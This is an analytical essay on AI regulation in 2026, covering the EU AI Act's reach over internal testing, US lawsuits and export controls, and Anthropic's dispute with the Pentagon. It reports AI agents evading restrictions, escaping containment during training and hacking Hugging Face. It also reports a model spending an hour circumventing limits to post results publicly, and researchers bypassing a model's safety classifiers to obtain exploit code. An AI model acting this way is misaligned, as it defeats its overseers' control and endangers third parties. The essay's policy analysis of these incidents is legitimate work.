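The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models or AI systems on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that both the development and the putting into service must meet this condition, so a model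 built for sale does not qualify just because scientists use it.

A company can put a system into service without selling it, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If a developer gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent built on an unreleased model, it has supplied an AI system for its own use in the EU. Because the developer built its own model into the agent, the model would also count as being on the market. On this reading, which Pistillo finds persuasive, the duties for general-purpose models could begin before the developer has any customers. The Act might also apply to an agent used only by engineers in San Francisco if its output was used in the EU.

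The opposing case is also reasonable. The Act uses the term "putting into service" only for systems, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the Dublin engineers used the agent only to develop the next model, the developer could argue that this was research. Pistillo accepts that the question is still open.

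The July incidents are harder to bring within the Act than the coding agent, because the models were being tested and had not been put to work for the company. Pistillo places testing before internal deployment outside the Act. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, replied that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The wording seems to favour Scannell, since a company chooses to supply a system, and OpenAI was trying to contain its models.

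The Commission may have a better argument based on the duties of companies that already sell advanced models. Pistillo points out that, under the Code of Practice, their duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Signatories also promised to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks were acceptable. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. This argument fits Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic calls production models, better than OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for the market.

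Soares (2026), in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, notes that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect days after the first reported case of this kind. OpenAI may therefore argue that the Commission can't fine it for what happened in July.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. In October its AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first such requests went to providers of the most advanced models and covered subjects including security and outside evaluation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies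 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

### American lawsuits over testing

California sued OpenAI over conduct of this kind on 16 November 2026, in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the one on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The first allegation does not depend on OpenAI having released anything. If a court accepts it,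 developers could be liable for careless testing even where no AI law covers the test.

A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI, arguing that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such laws were written for people who break into computers deliberately, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

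### Reviews, safety cases and evaluators

Several instruments apply to development itself. They differ mainly in when they apply and who makes the decision.

| Instrument | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Review before internal use | Before staff start using a model | Usually the developer |
| Safety case | Before a risky test, a training run or a release | The developer writes it, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it |
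| Evaluators inside the company | Throughout development | Outside experts or officials, depending on the powers they have |
| Waiting period | Before a new model helps to build the next one | The developer, or lawmakers who set a minimum |
| Capability limit | When a model reaches an agreed level | Developers acting together, or a regulator |

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. A 24-hour review can't easily reproduce long tasks on a real network.

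In July, OpenAI described a similar incident with a model built for long tasks. The model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI paused access and built a new monitor, which caught considerably more of the earlier misconduct when OpenAI replayed it. Monitoring therefore needs to continue after a review before internal use. Such a review would also have come too late for the model behind the Hugging Face breach, which first got onto the internet during training.

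A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. For a hacking test, a developer might have to show that the agents could not reach the internet, and include the results of serious attempts to break out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced safety cases in November, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access. If OpenAI had required a safety case in July, its team's observations from May would have contradicted any claim that the test was isolated, but the reviewer would have needed to know about them.

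A developer can also argue about what its own rules require. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the framework's highest risk level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the July breach might show that OpenAI had already reached that level. However, the promise is voluntary. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and EU law, but it covers models deployed externally and only "in some cases" those used internally.

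Outside evaluators are less likely to accept a company's favourable reading of the rules, but they depend on access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the early signs in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers a wider set of records and lets staff share confidential information. Both companies set these terms themselves, whereas the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

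### Amodei's proposal for slowing development

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked lawmakers to require independent evaluation and regular reports on a developer's overall risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. The essay calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

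If a new model has a hidden fault and immediately starts writing training code for the next one, the fault could affect both. Testing before public release doesn't address this problem. A delay before the model starts this work is meant to give people time to look for faults, though it helps only if they use the time well and can find the fault.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer.

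The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The estimate covers one company's choice, so it does not show what a legal waiting period for every leading developer would achieve. It also measures only the time gained, not the value of security work done during the delay, which could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

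David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is fair, since large companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than start-ups can, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft of federal law. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would slow the company with the strongest new model first and might let rivals catch up. The power to block training could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on whether officials used it mainly against them or against newcomers.

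### Measuring a limit on capability

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

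To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

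A perplexity limit has some advantages over a fixed compute threshold. It accounts for gains from more efficient training, and a developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during training and stop when the model reaches the limit, without first letting an agent attempt anything dangerous. To compare results, however, companies would have to use the same test text and adjust for token size, because models divide text into tokens differently.

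Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A company might, for example, make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it less able to write software.

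Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The Hugging Face case strengthens this objection, because OpenAI's research model first evaded its restrictions during reinforcement learning. Regulators could add direct tests of what agents can do, but testing their hacking ability itself requires secure containment.

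## Security powers used on commercial models, 2026

Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's capability limits depend on developers' consent or a new law. In June 2026 the US government used export rules to cut off access to two of Anthropic's commercial models without the company's consent or a new law. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had tried to exclude Anthropic from military work because of two limits in the company's contract terms.

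### From voluntary review to export order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models to include. A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

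A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14. Taking part was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, still expected some pressure on developers, because a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts.

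Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, when the agencies had barely started the review. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

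Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had not agreed (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

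At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in any country. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

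The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. If the company had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with the same weakness. The order therefore made more sense as a response to foreign spies than to hackers in general.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

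*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement because Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose it if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic was therefore cooperating on future releases under the threat of a licence requirement, four weeks after an executive order had ruled out compulsory licensing.

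The effect may have spread to other companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step.

### Does a prompt count as an export?

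Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comments that usually precede a new regulation. The department has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds the tool familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

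The letter also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip designer in Texas who shows secret blueprints to a Canadian colleague there may have exported them to Canada.

Suppose a Canadian engineer working for a San Francisco software firm on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to find and fix the flaws in her firm's code. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back a few paragraphs and corrected code. Has Anthropic exported anything to Canada?

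The engineer is a foreign person under the rules, though she would not be if she had a green card. The harder issue is whether the model is "technology", which the rules define roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights fit this definition best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, but the engineer never receives them. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

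Even if the model counts as technology, giving her access is an export only if Anthropic "released" it to her. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had also said that remote use of software was not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January, the House voted to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the Bureau did not already have that power.

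One of the government's two replies is that a rival laboratory could train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. On this view, access gives away some of the technology even though the weights stay on the server. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports leave out finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code.

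The other reply, which Rozenshtein suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that a model's answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be technology, if someone needs that information to build or use controlled hacking software. Anthropic would plainly have released the answer to whoever asked for it. This is a better argument. It supports controls on dangerous answers, but it doesn't obviously support a ban on every answer, including the engineer's corrected code, unless the filters are so weak that officials can't trust them to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

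So the engineer has probably not received an export, or at least the government would have to stretch its own earlier rules to show that she had. An engineer at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights would be in a different position, and the law is much clearer in her case. Rozenshtein points out that a control limited to the weights could have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

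The letter also made an odd choice of regulation, citing a rule on military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Canada is not among them, and the letter did not explain how a visa holder writing code for a private firm posed the risk that rule addresses. The letter also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that this power requires.

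Other laws might not have worked much better. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and raised this argument among others. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented the company. So no court decided whether a prompt can be an export, and the department could make the same claim again.

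### Acting quickly and explaining why

David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the export letter was a last resort. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks.

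Speed matters in a case like this because attackers will still know about any vulnerability they have found, even if the developer later closes access. Drafting a public rule takes months, and a public notice describing the weakness could help attackers find it. Officials also had reason to worry about more than one technique, because Fable 5 contains the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and only the safeguards keep the public from its full hacking ability. Anthropic (2026) had conceded this weakness when it released the model, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that someone would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually.

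Anthropic replied that this technique revealed little. It tested several older models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, foreign attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

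The timing fits either account. Officials may have lifted the controls after 18 days because they had strengthened their systems, or because a closer look showed that the bypass was minor.

Companies and governments also had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with four measures:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do;
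- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone else could find it.

According to Anthropic's figures, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, but would be unwise to let the companies do all the scoring.

The objections to the process hold even if the security fear was justified. The letter was secret and gave no details of the evidence. It set no standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back, or that a competitor could use to avoid the same treatment. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it acted, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the action. These facts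 don't prove a political motive, but a published standard would have made one easier to rule out.

The ban also affected people with no part in the dispute. More than 100 security researchers objected that it hindered their defensive work, Baran reports. Developers in India lost the models overnight, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). A hospital in Toronto that used Fable 5 for its paperwork would also have lost access, because export law, which is designed to deny technology to rival states, gave officials no practical way to distinguish the hospital from a foreign intelligence service in an afternoon.

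Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence, and the bills before Congress in December would create one. Just Security observes that until such a law passes, the department may be limited to sending private letters to individual companies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

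Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

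In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

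On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He warned that if it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The act lets the government direct private production for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

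Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising official policy, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic might secretly interfere with its models after delivery, but backed away from that argument when the evidence showed that the company had no access that would let it do so. It then argued mainly that it had lost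 trust in the company. Lin noted that officials had continued negotiating with Anthropic right after the designation and were still discussing work with its Mythos model in sensitive areas.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on the other statute. In April it had refused to suspend the designation under that statute while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss for one company against having a court manage military technology during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see keeping Claude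 in its systems as a security risk, and that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, steal data through it or otherwise manipulate it. In her view, the statute's history concerned hostile states, whereas Anthropic was a contractor openly insisting on its own terms. Her reading seems the more natural one for a law about supply chains, but judges usually defer to the military on risk, and the majority did so here.

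On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes, so the designation upheld by the Washington court still applied to Anthropic despite its win in California. The dispute was already becoming less important in practice. By September the Pentagon's technology chief reported that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

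### What a contract can control

The Pentagon had promised to follow Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not stop anything. If an officer had used Claude to search through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic could have brought a claim for breach of contract, but only if someone had told it about the search.

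A developer can also build limits into the model, which work without anyone monitoring its use. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic then worked with the agency to stop these refusals. Built-in limits are harder for a customer to ignore, but cruder, because a model can rarely tell who is asking or what they will do with the answer.

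Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product. A commander who has planned an operation around a model can't stop halfway to negotiate with its maker. But Anthropic's two limits were in the contract from the start, and a buyer can plan around a known limit or choose another product. The argument is stronger against a supplier that can change or withdraw a model during an operation. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum addressed that danger in June by requiring suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on.

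As a buyer, the Pentagon could already insist on "all lawful uses" and choose companies that accepted, and Lin's ruling left it free to do so. The supply-chain designation went further, extending to other companies' contracts, although the government narrowed its claims in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records the government's statements that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government also accepted that the designation Lin was considering would not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system.

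| Power | What its holder could do | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage terms | Forbid two military uses | Anthropic could not see or block a breach |
| The Pentagon's choice of supplier | Demand "all lawful uses" and buy elsewhere | It could not make Anthropic agree |
| Supply-chain designation | Keep Claude out of certain military contracts | Contractors could use Claude for other work |
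| Defense Production Act | Perhaps compel Anthropic to supply Claude | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| Export letter | Require a licence for foreign users | No court tested whether it could cover prompts |

Civilian AI law offered neither side much help. The state frontier laws cover a developer's own safety practices, so they don't determine which military orders a model may help carry out. Constantin points out that a European laboratory that refused a military use would also have only its contract to rely on, because of the AI Act's military exemption.

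Military policy left the same gap, because the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. A contract for all lawful uses would therefore probably permit some of them. For a time, one of the firmest American limits on using a leading model in autonomous weapons was a clause in a private company's terms of service. Voters had no say in that clause, and a company under financial pressure could drop it. The clause also lost most of its effect when the Pentagon changed suppliers, unless the new suppliers asked for something similar. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

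### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war and says that people made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). One of these tools was Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence such as satellite images to help officers find and choose targets.

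Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many officers work at the same time and planners may have prepared much of the list months earlier. But this pace leaves less time for second checks that might catch errors in the underlying information.

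One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The deaths and the location are better established than the cause. American officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir, which is not a neutral source, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

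Claude's role is even less certain. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty is believable, because the undisputed facts in the California case show that Anthropic could not see how the military used its models. Claude might have summarised a report about the site, helped to rank it among other targets, or played no part in the strike. Even if Claude processed information about the target, investigators would need to know whether it introduced an error or passed on an old record that a person had entered.

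Each possibility would call for a different remedy. If the records were outdated, the military would need better intelligence work, with or without AI. If a model wrongly described the building, it would need further testing before anyone used it for targeting, and perhaps its developer should have a duty to help investigate. If officers approved the target because the system had suggested it, the military would have to give them more time and a reason to disagree.

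Anthropic's two limits would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. The contract dispute was about weapons that act without human approval. If an officer approved the strike, it was not fully autonomous, and press accounts describe people who approved a target and may have trusted the machine too much. The company's terms also allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.
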